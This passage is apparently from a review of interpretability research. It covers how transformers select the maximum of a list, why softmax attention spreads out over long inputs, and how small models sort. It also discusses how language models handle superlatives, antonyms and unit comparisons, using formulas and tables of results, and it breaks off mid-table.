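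Only two routes lead from the input to the logits. One goes through the head, and the other goes straight from the embedding of the last number. Gross and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices along both routes and found a simple algorithm:

- The score that the head gives a number depends almost entirely on the number's size. It rises by an average of 1.236 from one number to the next, wherever the number stands in the list.
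- The head copies what it attends to. Attending to 47 raises the logit of "47" by about 22 more than the average other logit. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and the maximum is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.
- The direct route changes the logits by only about 2.5, which rarely matters.

### How much attention the maximum gets

The softmax function turns the head's scores s into attention weights. For item i,

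weight of i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Dividing the top and bottom by the exponential of the highest score gives the weight of the maximum:

weight of the maximum = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−gap) over the other items)

The gap is how far an item's score lies below the highest score. In these models, a number that is d smaller than the maximum has a gap of 1.236d, so it adds exp(−1.236d), or about 0.29 to the power of d, to the sum. In the list 12, 47, 30, 45, the 47 adds 1, the 45 adds 0.29² = 0.084, and the other two add less than a billionth. The weight of 47 is therefore 1/1.084 = 0.92.

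| List | Sum over the other numbers | Weight of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 30, 40 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 12, 47, 30, 45 | 0.084 | 0.92 |
| 12, 47, 30, 46 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 46, 47, 46, 46 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The model can still answer correctly when the weight is well below 1, since "47" only needs the highest logit. In the last row, 47 gets 0.53 of the attention and the three 46s share 0.47. If copying works equally well for both numbers, the logit of "47" is higher than that of "46" by about 0.07 × 22 = 1.5. The direct route can change the logits by more than that, so errors are most likely on lists like this one.

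With a fourth 46, the four copies would together get 4 × 0.29 = 1.16 times as much attention as 47. For the maximum to outweigh n copies of the runner-up, its attention score must exceed theirs by more than the natural logarithm of n. A long list doesn't necessarily dilute attention this much. If it contains 47 and every smaller number once, the smaller numbers together get only 0.41 times as much attention as 47, which still gets 0.71 of the total. In these models, the dilution depends mostly on how many items lie close to the maximum.

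### Turning the explanation into a proof

If this account of the models is right, it should let someone guarantee their accuracy without running them on every list. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of doing this, each a computer-assisted proof that a model's accuracy is at least some value. The table shows three of them.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
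| Run the model on all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first method requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the list multiplies the computation by more than 64. The second uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For a fixed maximum and last number, if the model is right when the remaining numbers are all 12 and when they are all 30, it is also right for mixtures of 12 and 30. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

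The third method relies on the whole explanation. For example, it uses the finding that scores depend mainly on size to treat all sufficiently small numbers together. The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The models are just as accurate as before, but the proof can guarantee only 70.2% accuracy.

Part of this loss comes from gaps in the explanation. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to verify the copying step with little computation, apparently because they don't know how the model fits 64 numbers into vectors with only 32 entries. They also couldn't explain why noise in the weights does so little harm. The scores come from multiplying several matrices, each a simple main pattern plus some noise. In the real models, the noise stays small after multiplication, but a proof that assumes the worst possible combination must allow for an error orders of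 magnitude larger, which makes its guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the noise doesn't build up.

Another part of the loss comes from how the proofs combine error terms. When two terms depend on the same number, a simple bound takes the worst case of each separately, as if the number could be 5 in one term and 60 in the other. Reducing this mismatch raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the model or the basic account of it. A low guarantee therefore doesn't directly measure how much of the mechanism remains unknown. But guarantees do reflect how well the explanation fits, since among proofs of the same type they tended to be higher for models whose scores were closer to a single pattern.

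These models receive each number as one token. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public puzzle for interpretability researchers, includes a two-layer model that receives numbers up to 99 as separate digits, as Qwen does. This model also reaches 100% accuracy without MLPs, but it must combine the tens and ones before it can find the maximum.

### Why attention spreads out over long lists

An attention head that works on short lists may fail on much longer ones. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with one attention head to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets.

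| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

They proved that this spreading is unavoidable for ordinary softmax attention. Suppose that all scores lie between m and M. The top of the softmax fraction is at most exp(M), and the bottom is at least n × exp(m), so

weight of any item ≤ exp(M − m) / n

Doubling the length of the list halves this ceiling. The scores have fixed limits however long the input is, because a transformer has a finite vocabulary and its layers can't produce arbitrarily large vectors from it. The weight of every token therefore approaches zero as the number of tokens grows.

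The input length at which this matters depends on the range of the scores. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, the average range across its heads was 5.69. For a head with that range, the ceiling is exp(5.69)/4,000, or about 7%. For the head with the widest range, 14.78, the ceiling doesn't fall below 100% until the input has about 2.6 million tokens. In the four-number models, the scores range over nearly 78, so the ceiling is irrelevant and the problem is close runners-up. The theorem limits only the attention on any single token, so if a long list contains its largest number many times, those copies together can still get most of the attention.

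One remedy, tested by Veličković and colleagues, is to sharpen attention that is too spread out by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant but small amount, from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. A temperature of zero would put all the attention on the item with the highest score, but in large sets that is sometimes the wrong item. Veličković and colleagues present the method as a stopgap, since their theorem still applies to it.

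Other researchers change the softmax so that the theorem no longer applies. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s × log n, where s is adjustable. An item with a gap of g then adds n^(−sg) to the sum instead of exp(−g). Together, n such items add n^(1−sg), which shrinks as the list grows if sg is greater than 1. This works because the range of the scores now increases with input length.

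Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that log n is the critical rate in a simplified model. With less scaling, all tokens end up pointing in the same direction, and with more, they stop exchanging information. The researchers think this justifies the scaling already used in Qwen. But Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right rate depends on how many other scores lie within each distance of the highest. This reconciles earlier results, which ranged from √(log n) to (log n)². It also fits the example above, where 46 competes with 47 but 12 doesn't.

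Another option is to give low-scoring items no weight at all, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) does by replacing softmax with α-entmax. The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies the same spreading as the reason language models fail to find the right document among very many. It tests length-dependent scaling and a shortlist that removes most documents before the softmax.

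### Flags for the largest number so far

A model can also avoid making one head choose from the whole list by doing some of the comparison at each number. Hindupur and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the method for pairs also appears in prompts with three numbers. At each number after the first, the model computes a yes-or-no flag for whether that number is the largest so far. In "The maximum of 47, 82 and 65 is", this works as follows:

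1. At 82, neurons compare 82 with 47. By layer 15, the flag "yes" lies along one direction.
2. At 65, heads 14.14 and 14.18 bring in the sizes of 47 and 82. The residual stream adds them to the size of 65, each along its own direction. Neurons compare the three, and the flag is "no".
3. At the last token, head 20.27 attends to the position of the largest number. The state after layer 20 then encodes the answer "second".
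4. Later layers use this position to produce "82".

A "no" flag doesn't record where the largest number is. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first "yes" it finds. The first number always counts as "yes" because nothing comes before it.

| Numbers | Flag at the second | Flag at the third | Result of reading backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
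| 47, 82, 65 | Yes | No | Second |
| 47, 65, 82 | Yes | Yes | Third |
| 65, 47, 82 | No | Yes | Third |
| 82, 47, 65 | No | No | First |

Patching the size directions, the flags at both positions, and the two main directions of the layer 20 state affected the logits in each case, which supports the individual parts of the explanation. Patching those two directions had as much effect as patching the whole state at the last token. When that whole state was patched after successive layers, the average patching score rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55.

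However, the patches didn't always change the answer. The clean prompts contained three numbers, such as 82, 65 and 47, and the corrupt prompts replaced the 82 with a smaller number, such as 12. As with pairs, a successful patch should make the model answer 12. When the replaced number was first or second in the list, patches at the third number almost never did this.

That failure is what one would expect if the model reads the flags backwards. Suppose that a patch changes only the flag at the third number:

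| Corrupt prompt | Flag at the second | Flag at the third, before and after the patch | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 65 | Yes | Yes → No | 47 |
| 47, 12, 65 | No | Yes → No | 47 |
| 47, 65, 12 | Yes | No → Yes | 12 |

The expected answer is 12 only in the last row. In the first two rows, the patch removes 65 as the answer, but the remaining flags indicate 47. The patching score would still rise, because it compares only the logits of "12" and "65". Patches that were too weak could produce the same pattern, so counting how often the patched model answers 47 would be useful.

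Nobody has explained how head 20.27 finds the right position or how later layers turn a position into a number, and Hindupur and colleagues leave both questions to future work. The head could find the position if its scores combine a large bonus for a "yes" with a smaller one for coming later in the list, but this has not been tested.

It is also unclear whether the method extends to longer lists. They tested accuracy on up to 20 numbers and describe the model as very good at long lists, but they traced the computation only for three. At the third number, the sizes of both earlier numbers have separate directions and arrive through separate heads. Doing the same at the twentieth number would take 19 extra directions. Carrying forward only the largest size so far would take fewer directions, but the flags don't contain that size.

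### How small transformers sort

A simple way to sort numbers is to repeat a search like the one for the maximum, writing the smallest number first, then the smallest of those left, and so on. The model doesn't need to keep track of which numbers it has used, because it can continue from the last one it wrote.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies sorting in a one-layer model without MLPs, which McDougall first analysed in 2023. The input is a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, followed by a separator and the sorted list so far. If the model has just written 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, an attention head gives 12 the highest score, 15 a lower one and 10 almost none, and then copies 12.

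The scores of 12 and 15 differ by the gap of 3 multiplied by how steeply scores fall with distance. Steeper scores make neighbours easier to separate, but a head can keep them steep only over a limited range of numbers. That may be why the model's two heads divided the numbers into blocks, each head copying the numbers in its own blocks. The blocks were smaller when the training lists had smaller gaps.

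Training on lists with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7 changed what the heads did. One head copied all numbers, while the other slightly lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. Removing the second head didn't affect accuracy but made the model a little less confident.

This way of sorting fails when a number appears twice, because the next number may equal the last one. Qi and Zhong, in a write-up from a 2023 machine learning bootcamp, found that another tiny model had learned a method that handles duplicates. It can compute any place in the sorted list directly. Counting places from k = 0, the item at place k is the x that maximises

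f(x) = sum of min(0, aᵢ − x) over all items aᵢ + (k + 0.5)x

For the list 2, 5, 9, the middle place is k = 1. When x is below 2, no item lowers the sum, and f rises by 1.5 per step. Between 2 and 5, the first item subtracts 1 per step, so f rises by only 0.5. Beyond 5, two items subtract 1 each and f falls by 0.5 per step, so the peak is at 5, the correct answer.

In the model, each number contributes one of these bent lines to the logits, and the head adds them up by attending almost equally to all numbers. Attention to a marker at the start of the input supplies the last term. This method doesn't need sharp attention, but because attention averages over the list, the right answer's lead over its neighbours shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

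The model with this method could attend to the whole input in both directions, and it failed on only two of a million difficult lists. A model restricted to earlier tokens, as language models are, sorted 96.8% of difficult lists correctly. Given six 8s and four 9s, for instance, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. Qi and Zhong think that this model started to learn the simpler method, which uses the last number written, and never fully switched away from it. When they prevented the model from using that number, accuracy rose to 100%.

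### Two sorting algorithms from the same training

Even identical training can produce different algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All of them learned to sort perfectly. But when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others failed on every list.

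Only the models that needed both attention layers could also sort lists much longer than those in training. In longer lists, the numbers are closer together. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 128 are about 8 apart on average, but in a list of all 128, every gap is 1. The models that relied on one attention layer failed on consecutive numbers even in short lists. Such lists are so rare among random ones that the failures hardly affected training.

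In most of the other models, the first layer alone could handle gaps of 1, and the second layer contributed more at larger gaps. At medium gaps, the first layer's attention seems to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second layer seems to search between the current number and that limit. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to chosen numbers. When the current number was 250, the second layer's strongest attention usually fell between 250 and the chosen number. Its position moved up as the chosen number increased, then levelled off around 300.

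Small changes to the scale of the starting weights determined which algorithm a model learned. When both layers' starting weights had the same scale, 26% of models used both attention layers. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero.

The pattern was reversed for finding the minimum, where models that used only one attention layer did better on long lists. Models that used both layers did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists grow. They handled duplicates better, which may be hard for a single layer because n copies of the runner-up require a score gap above log n. Whether using more of the network helps therefore depends on which difficult cases longer lists contain.

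### Does a pretrained model ever hold a full ranking?

None of these sorting methods needs a complete ranking. The model fills one position at a time, using the numbers it has already written to find the next. A language model could sort a list the same way, so a correctly sorted answer doesn't show that the model represented the whole order at once.

The flags in Qwen don't contain the whole order either. Both flags are "no" for (82, 65, 47) and for (82, 47, 65), so they don't distinguish second place from third. The state at the third number contains the sizes of all three numbers. Qwen could compute a ranking from them, but the experiments don't show that it does.

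The best evidence that transformers form a full ranking comes from items they have learned to order. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order of 10 to 20 items. The models also compared distant items correctly, and were more confident the further apart the items were. With 15 items, positions along the main direction of the embeddings correlated at 0.96 with the true ranks.

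*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) offers a reason for this kind of result. Giving each item a single number as its rank makes all comparisons consistent and takes smaller weights than memorising each pair. Singh proves that, under simplified conditions, the smallest embeddings that separate all neighbours lie on a line at equal distances. In the trained models, the items at the ends were further apart. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal distances. The order was also fragile, since the models became worse at distant pairs again when training continued.

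Singh found a weaker version of this in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The digits 0 to 9 were roughly in order along one of the main directions of variation (a correlation of 0.81), and so were words for sizes. Months were less well ordered (0.41), possibly because the calendar is a cycle. But the model processed each item alone, so it had learned these orders in training. The results don't show that it can rank a new list in a prompt, and Singh didn't test whether the model uses these directions.

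A better test would use an order that exists only in the prompt. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) uses such a task. A transformer sees the eight neighbouring pairs from an order of nine arbitrary symbols, shuffled, and then has to compare two of the symbols. For written numbers, researchers could ask a model to put 82, 47 and 65 in descending order and look for a direction that encodes which number comes second. Before the model starts writing, they could swap second and third place along that direction without changing the numbers' sizes. If the model has stored a ranking and uses it, it should write 82, 47, 65, but if it works out each place as it goes, it should still write 82, 65, 47.

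## Comparative and superlative words

Users more often ask for the smallest country in Europe or the cheapest flight than for the maximum of 47, 82 and 65, so the model has to infer from the words what to compare and whether to look for the highest or lowest value. Handling a superlative involves two abilities that are easy to confuse but don't depend on each other: turning "small" into "smallest", and finding the item that "smallest" describes. Experiments on models' internals have covered the word forms much more thoroughly than the search for the item.

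### What "the smallest country in Europe" refers to

The phrase combines a gradable property (area), a direction (towards the low end of the scale) and a comparison set (the countries in Europe), and the answer depends on all three.

| Phrase | Property | Direction | Comparison set | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The smallest country in Europe" | Area | Low | Countries in Europe | Vatican City |
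| "The largest country in Europe" | Area | High | Countries in Europe | Russia |
| "The smallest country", in an article on the European Union | Area | Low | EU members | Malta |

Comparative and superlative words often don't specify which property is being compared. Vatican City is the smallest country by both area and population, but the second smallest is Monaco by area and Tuvalu by population.

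A comparative usually names its own standard. "Malta is smaller than Luxembourg" needs a property and a direction, but only one other item. The plain adjective is harder in one respect, because "a small country" requires a cutoff. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, used a formula fitted to how people use the word "tall":

cutoff = largest − k × (largest − smallest), with k around 0.29

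If the objects in a picture range in size from 30 to 120, those above about 94 count as big, while "biggest" needs no cutoff. The best model tested, an older kind of network that combines images with text, judged sentences with "biggest" and "smallest" correctly 99.9% of the time. It scored 88% on "big" and "small" when it also had to restrict the comparison to one kind of shape, such as the rectangles. But the superlative test used pictures with only one kind of shape, so the model never had to work out which objects to compare for a superlative.

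### When the text leaves out the comparison set

In "Tom went fishing with his friends. He caught the largest fish," the comparison set is the fish that the group caught that day, but the sentence with the superlative doesn't mention the group. *Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024) annotated 3,146 superlatives from encyclopedia articles, product reviews, dialogues, news and novels. About 42% left at least one element of the comparison implicit.

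They asked GPT-4 what each superlative compared with what, and graded its answers by hand.

| Superlatives | Text that GPT-4 saw | Correct item | Correct comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | One sentence | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| With implicit elements | One sentence | 87.1% | 69.7% |
| With implicit elements | Whole paragraph | 84.0% | 62.9% |

GPT-4 identified the comparison set less accurately than the item. It did worse when given the whole paragraph, even though the paragraph often contains the missing information, probably because a longer text adds restrictions that a correct answer has to include. In one review, the writer loved Mona the most of all the characters "excluding the main ones". GPT-4 answered that Mona was being compared with all the other characters, omitting both the exclusion and the book they came from.

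Pyatkin and colleagues also trained T5, an older language model, to write comparison sets in a formal notation. The model matched the annotation exactly in 25% of cases when given one sentence and 31% when given more context. Two human annotators matched each other exactly in only 33% of cases, so this measure counts many reasonable answers as wrong.

Some superlatives have two readings. "John put the tallest plant on the table" can mean the tallest plant of all, or a taller plant than anyone else put there. T5 always chose a comparison set of the right type when a preceding sentence favoured the first reading, and did so in 87% of cases when it favoured the second.

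Both models are long outdated, so these scores are only of historical interest. They also measure only what the models wrote. A model could name the right set when asked and still not use it to choose an item.

### From "tall" to "tallest"

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence on word forms. They asked whether everything that GPT-J does between reading an adjective and producing its superlative amounts to one simple formula:

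output ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the residual stream at the adjective's last token in a middle layer, and the output is the final layer's vector. W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a scaling factor. They obtained these from the model itself instead of training a probe:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The superlative form of tall is", preceded by solved examples.
2. Compute how a tiny change in each entry of s would change each entry of the output. These derivatives form a matrix.
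3. Average the matrices for eight adjectives to get W.
4. For each of the eight, subtract Ws from the real output, and average the remainders to get b.
5. Multiply W by β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, because the averaged derivatives underestimate how much the output changes from one word to another.

They then applied the formula to new adjectives and measured its faithfulness, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same first token as the full model. They also ran a causal test. They inverted the formula to calculate how s would have to change for the model to give another adjective's superlative, made that change inside the model and checked the answer. The table gives the success rates for both tests.

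| Relation | Example | Faithfulness | Causal edits | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | tall → taller | 98% | 94% | 10 |
| Superlative | tall → tallest | 93% | 99% | 10 |
| Antonym | tall → short | 69% | 86% | 8 |
| A country's largest city | France → Paris | 92% | 99% | 10 |
| A country's capital | France → Paris | 88% | 99% | 3 |
| A company's chief executive | Apple → Tim Cook | 6% | 31% | 6 |

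From layer 10 onward, about a third of the way through GPT-J's 28 layers, a linear map plus a constant is nearly enough to produce the superlative. This describes the net effect of the later layers but doesn't show which heads or MLPs are responsible.

The findings concern words like "tallest" and hardly apply to phrases like "most expensive", where the model has to produce a separate word and then repeat the adjective. The 79 different superlatives in the data begin with 77 different tokens, so at most three of them can begin with "most".

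*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested whether the constant b is necessary by comparing the full formula with Ws alone in GPT-J. Across 14 relations between word forms, such as "child" and "children" or "teach" and "teacher", Ws alone matched the model 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full formula. For other relations, including facts and word meanings, the figures were 40% and 61%. Methods that only added a fixed vector couldn't reproduce the word forms, which is evidence against the idea that a model stores each ending as a vector to add to the word.

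The adjective relations in this study include adding "un-", "over-" and "-ness". Xia and Kalita left out comparatives and gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", because of problems in preparing the data. The 90% is an average over many kinds of word forms, with no separate figure for superlatives, so the 93% from Hernandez and colleagues is the better number to cite for them.

Both studies compare only first tokens, which can hide a missing ending. When Xia and Kalita examined the "-ness" words, the linear map's top token was the complete word in 7 cases, only the stem in 35 and wrong in 6. If a tokenizer splits a rare superlative into the adjective and "est", a map that only copies the adjective would be scored as correct. Common superlatives often have their own token, so this probably affects only part of the results. Counting whole words would show how large that part is.

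Other evidence suggests that models preserve information about word forms at every depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on models ranging from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B to recognise grammatical forms such as plurals and past tenses. For English, accuracy stayed between about 90% and 100% in every layer. Comparatives and superlatives were among the categories with the most errors, and accuracy was generally lower for rare categories. They could also change the form a probe detected by adding the average difference between two forms' activations, but they judged success by the probe's classification, not by the text the model then generated.

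### Superlative questions with stored answers

The row for largest cities in the table above is a warning about superlative questions. The formula receives only the vector for France, yet it nearly always gives the model's answer. It has no step that compares the populations of Paris, Marseille and Lyon. The simplest explanation is that the vector already contains "Paris" as a fact about France. In many countries the largest city is also the capital, which makes the fact even easier to store. (The test was small, with only 16 countries left after the solved examples.)

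Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, support this explanation with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They built a readout from neutral prompts such as "France is known for", which don't ask for any particular fact. For 42% of the 24 countries, the largest city was among the readout's top five tokens, although the prompt didn't mention size or cities. The capital reached the top five equally often. Across 28 relations, the readout's scores correlated at 0.74 with how well the formula from Hernandez and colleagues worked. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a fact is easy to decode linearly largely because the subject's vector already carries it. They excluded relations between adjectives because the prompt makes little sense with a word like "tall" as its subject.

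A model could also complete "The smallest country in Europe is" with "Vatican City" without representing any country's area, because that answer follows the phrase so often in ordinary text. An experiment on superlatives therefore needs comparison sets that are unlikely to occur in the training data, such as "Of Slovenia, Malta and Luxembourg, the smallest is".

### Opposites in the middle layers

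"Largest" and "smallest" describe opposite ends of the same property, so a model that handles both might rely on a general representation of opposites. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) searched for one in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences, such as "The word happy relates to sad", and trained probes to tell antonyms from synonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. Antonyms were the easiest to recognise. In Llama, accuracy on antonyms averaged 91% across layers and peaked at 98%, while accuracy on synonyms peaked at 74%.

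Diera and Scherp place the bulk of this information in the middle layers, partly because its "centre of mass" is close to half the model's depth for every relation. The centre of mass is an average of the layer numbers, in which each layer counts in proportion to the probe's accuracy there:

centre of mass = sum of (layer × accuracy) / sum of accuracies

This measure will be close to 0.5 whenever accuracy is similar in all layers. If a probe were right 91% of the time in every layer, the centre would be at exactly 0.5. Even if accuracy rose steadily from 80% in the first of 32 layers to 100% in the last, the centre would only move to 0.52. The layers with the highest accuracy are more informative, but they varied between models and had wide margins of error. The evidence fits a signal spread over most of the network better than one concentrated halfway through.

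Diera and Scherp also measured the effects of their interventions only on the probe, not on the model's own output. When they removed 256 sparse autoencoder features that the probe used to recognise antonyms in Llama, the probe abandoned the antonym label in 62% of cases. The study didn't include superlatives, and only 11% of its word pairs were adjectives. Recognising that two words are opposites is also a different task from producing an opposite, and neither task requires the model to choose an item from the other end of a scale.

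### Switching from "large" to "small"

A simplified picture helps to explain what a switch of direction involves. Let c stand for what "large" and "small" have in common, namely that both are about size, and let d stand for the direction:

large = c + d

small = c − d

To turn "large" into "small" or the reverse, a model has to keep c and reverse d. One matrix can do this for both words, but adding one fixed vector can't, because "large" requires adding −2d and "small" requires adding +2d.

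Some attention heads seem to contain such a matrix. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* analyses the part of a head that transforms what it copies, and finds heads that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south" in models of various sizes and designs.

A second line of work changes the instruction that the model follows. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for heads that carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. The method averages each head's output over many prompts with examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow". It then tests how far that average restores the right answer when the examples in a prompt are misleading. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the most effective heads. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the bare prompt "good:" makes a model answer "bad", as *Attention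 Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates.

This is causal evidence about the model's output, which the probing studies lack. By the argument above, a vector that works for both "good" and "bad" can't be the difference between the two words. It must act more like a command that later layers apply to whatever word is present.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates attention heads that write the correct answer from heads that work against it. One group of heads opposed the correct answer on a rule-following task but supported it when the researchers transferred the group to an antonym task. A head's effect on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another, and a head that helps a model give "cold" as the opposite of "hot" may not help it choose between the largest and the smallest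 country.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the operation and the word can be changed separately. Given a prompt for the opposite of "small", the model activates antonym features at the last position in the middle layers, while features at the word "small" represent size. Swapping the antonym features for synonym features makes the model give a synonym, and swapping the size features for heat features makes it give the opposite of "hot". Both swaps work in English, French and Chinese, even with features taken from English prompts. But the synonym features need to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changes, so this description of the mechanism is probably incomplete. The antonym features also seem to work partly by changing which positions attention heads attend to, and the analysis of features can't trace that effect.

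*BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) treats adjective intensity as a direction that can rank "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous". *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses a later version of the method, which derives the direction from the mildest and most extreme adjectives on some scales and uses it to rank adjectives on others. Intensity differs from size because "tiny" is more intense than "small", just as "huge" is more intense than "large". A single intensity direction therefore points towards both ends of the size scale. It might help a model represent what "smallest" and "largest" share, but it can't distinguish them. These studies also rank different adjectives rather than forms of the same adjective, so "-est" words may not lie further along this direction.

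### From the word to the item

These findings suggest a possible sequence for finding the item that a superlative describes. The table marks how well the evidence supports each step.

| Step | In "the smallest country in Europe" | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the scale | Area | Suggested | Models store properties such as population along partly separate directions, and size features affect which opposite Claude 3.5 Haiku gives |
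| Choose the direction | Low end | Suggested for words, untested for items | Antonym heads and function vectors turn words into their opposites |
| Find the comparison set | Countries in Europe | Untested inside models | GPT-4 often named the right set when asked |
| Select the extreme | Vatican City | Shown for written numbers in small transformers, untested for recalled sizes | Attention heads trained on the task select the largest number |

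The fourth step is the best understood, but almost all of the evidence is about maxima. With two items, a model that can find the larger could find the smaller by choosing the other position. With three, ruling out the largest still leaves two candidates. The "largest so far" flags in Qwen would not find a minimum either, so the model would need a second set of flags or some way to reverse the sizes before comparing them.

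A model may also combine steps. Here is an invented attention head that handles direction, comparison set and selection at once. The prompt lists three countries, and the head scores each of them by

score = direction × ln(area) + 10 if the country is in Europe

where the direction is −1 for "smallest" and +1 for "largest".

| Country | Area in km² | Score for "smallest" | Attention | Score for "largest" | Attention |
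|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | 300 | −5.7 | 0.00 | 5.7 | 0.00 |
| Malta | 316 | 4.2 | 0.89 | 15.8 | 0.11 |
| Luxembourg | 2,586 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 17.9 | 0.89 |

The Maldives is smaller than Malta, but the bonus for European countries excludes it in either case. Changing one sign moves most of the attention from Malta to Luxembourg. If a real model worked this way, researchers would find no separate stage that finds the comparison set, even though the model used the right set.

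An experiment on the direction of a comparison could use the prompt "Of Slovenia, Malta and Luxembourg, the smallest is" and a second version with "largest". Researchers would copy the activation at "smallest" into the run on "largest", one layer at a time. The answer should change from Slovenia to Malta. If the model often answered "Luxembourg", the middle country, the patch would be disturbing the comparison instead of reversing it. Repeating the test with age, price and height would show whether the model uses the same mechanism to set the direction on every scale or a separate one for each adjective.

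## Why units, mixed notation and close values cause errors

The question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" makes the property, the direction and the comparison set clear. A model can still get it wrong, because the smaller length has the larger number and the lengths differ by only 10 cm. Such errors can help identify the mechanism a model uses, since two mechanisms that agree on easy pairs may fail on different hard pairs. Most of the errors described below come from small open models that answer immediately. They help explain how those models compare quantities, but they don't show how often today's leading models make mistakes.

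### The distance effect

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Psychologists have known about this distance effect since 1967, and usually explain it with a mental number line on which people locate both numbers. People also take longer to compare 8 and 9 than 1 and 2, which suggests that the line is compressed.

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in six models, including BERT and GPT-2. They used the numbers 1 to 9 and assumed that two numbers are harder to compare when their vectors are more similar. On average, a straight line relating similarity to the distance between two numbers explained 95% of the variation in similarity, and a curve relating it to their ratio explained 79%.

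The 95% overstates how good the fit is, because all pairs with the same distance were averaged first, which left only eight points to fit. The models also didn't compare any numbers. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) did test GPT-3 on comparisons. The model was more confident when two animals differed more in size, but its confidence on plain numbers was too high for any effect to appear.

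A distance effect doesn't reveal much about the mechanism. A model that places values slightly wrongly on any scale will confuse close ones, wherever in the network it compares them. The absence of the effect is more informative. For example, errors on numbers hundreds apart led Levy and Geva to suspect that Llama 3 8B stores numbers digit by digit.

### Combining a numeral with a unit

Sasaki and colleagues measured how close two quantities are by a logarithmic margin. Let r be each numeral and s the size of its unit, in metres for lengths:

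margin = (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. With logarithms to base 10, a margin of 1 means that one quantity is ten times the other. The same four terms can also be grouped differently:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the unit difference is −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

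The two groupings correspond to two possible mechanisms. A model could convert both quantities to a common scale and then compare them, or compare the numerals and units separately and then combine the results. Either method gives the correct answer if the model carries it out exactly.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Five were base models and two were instruction-tuned. The numerals ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000, and there were five sets of units:

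| Setting | Units |
|---|---|
| Metric length | mm, cm, m, km |
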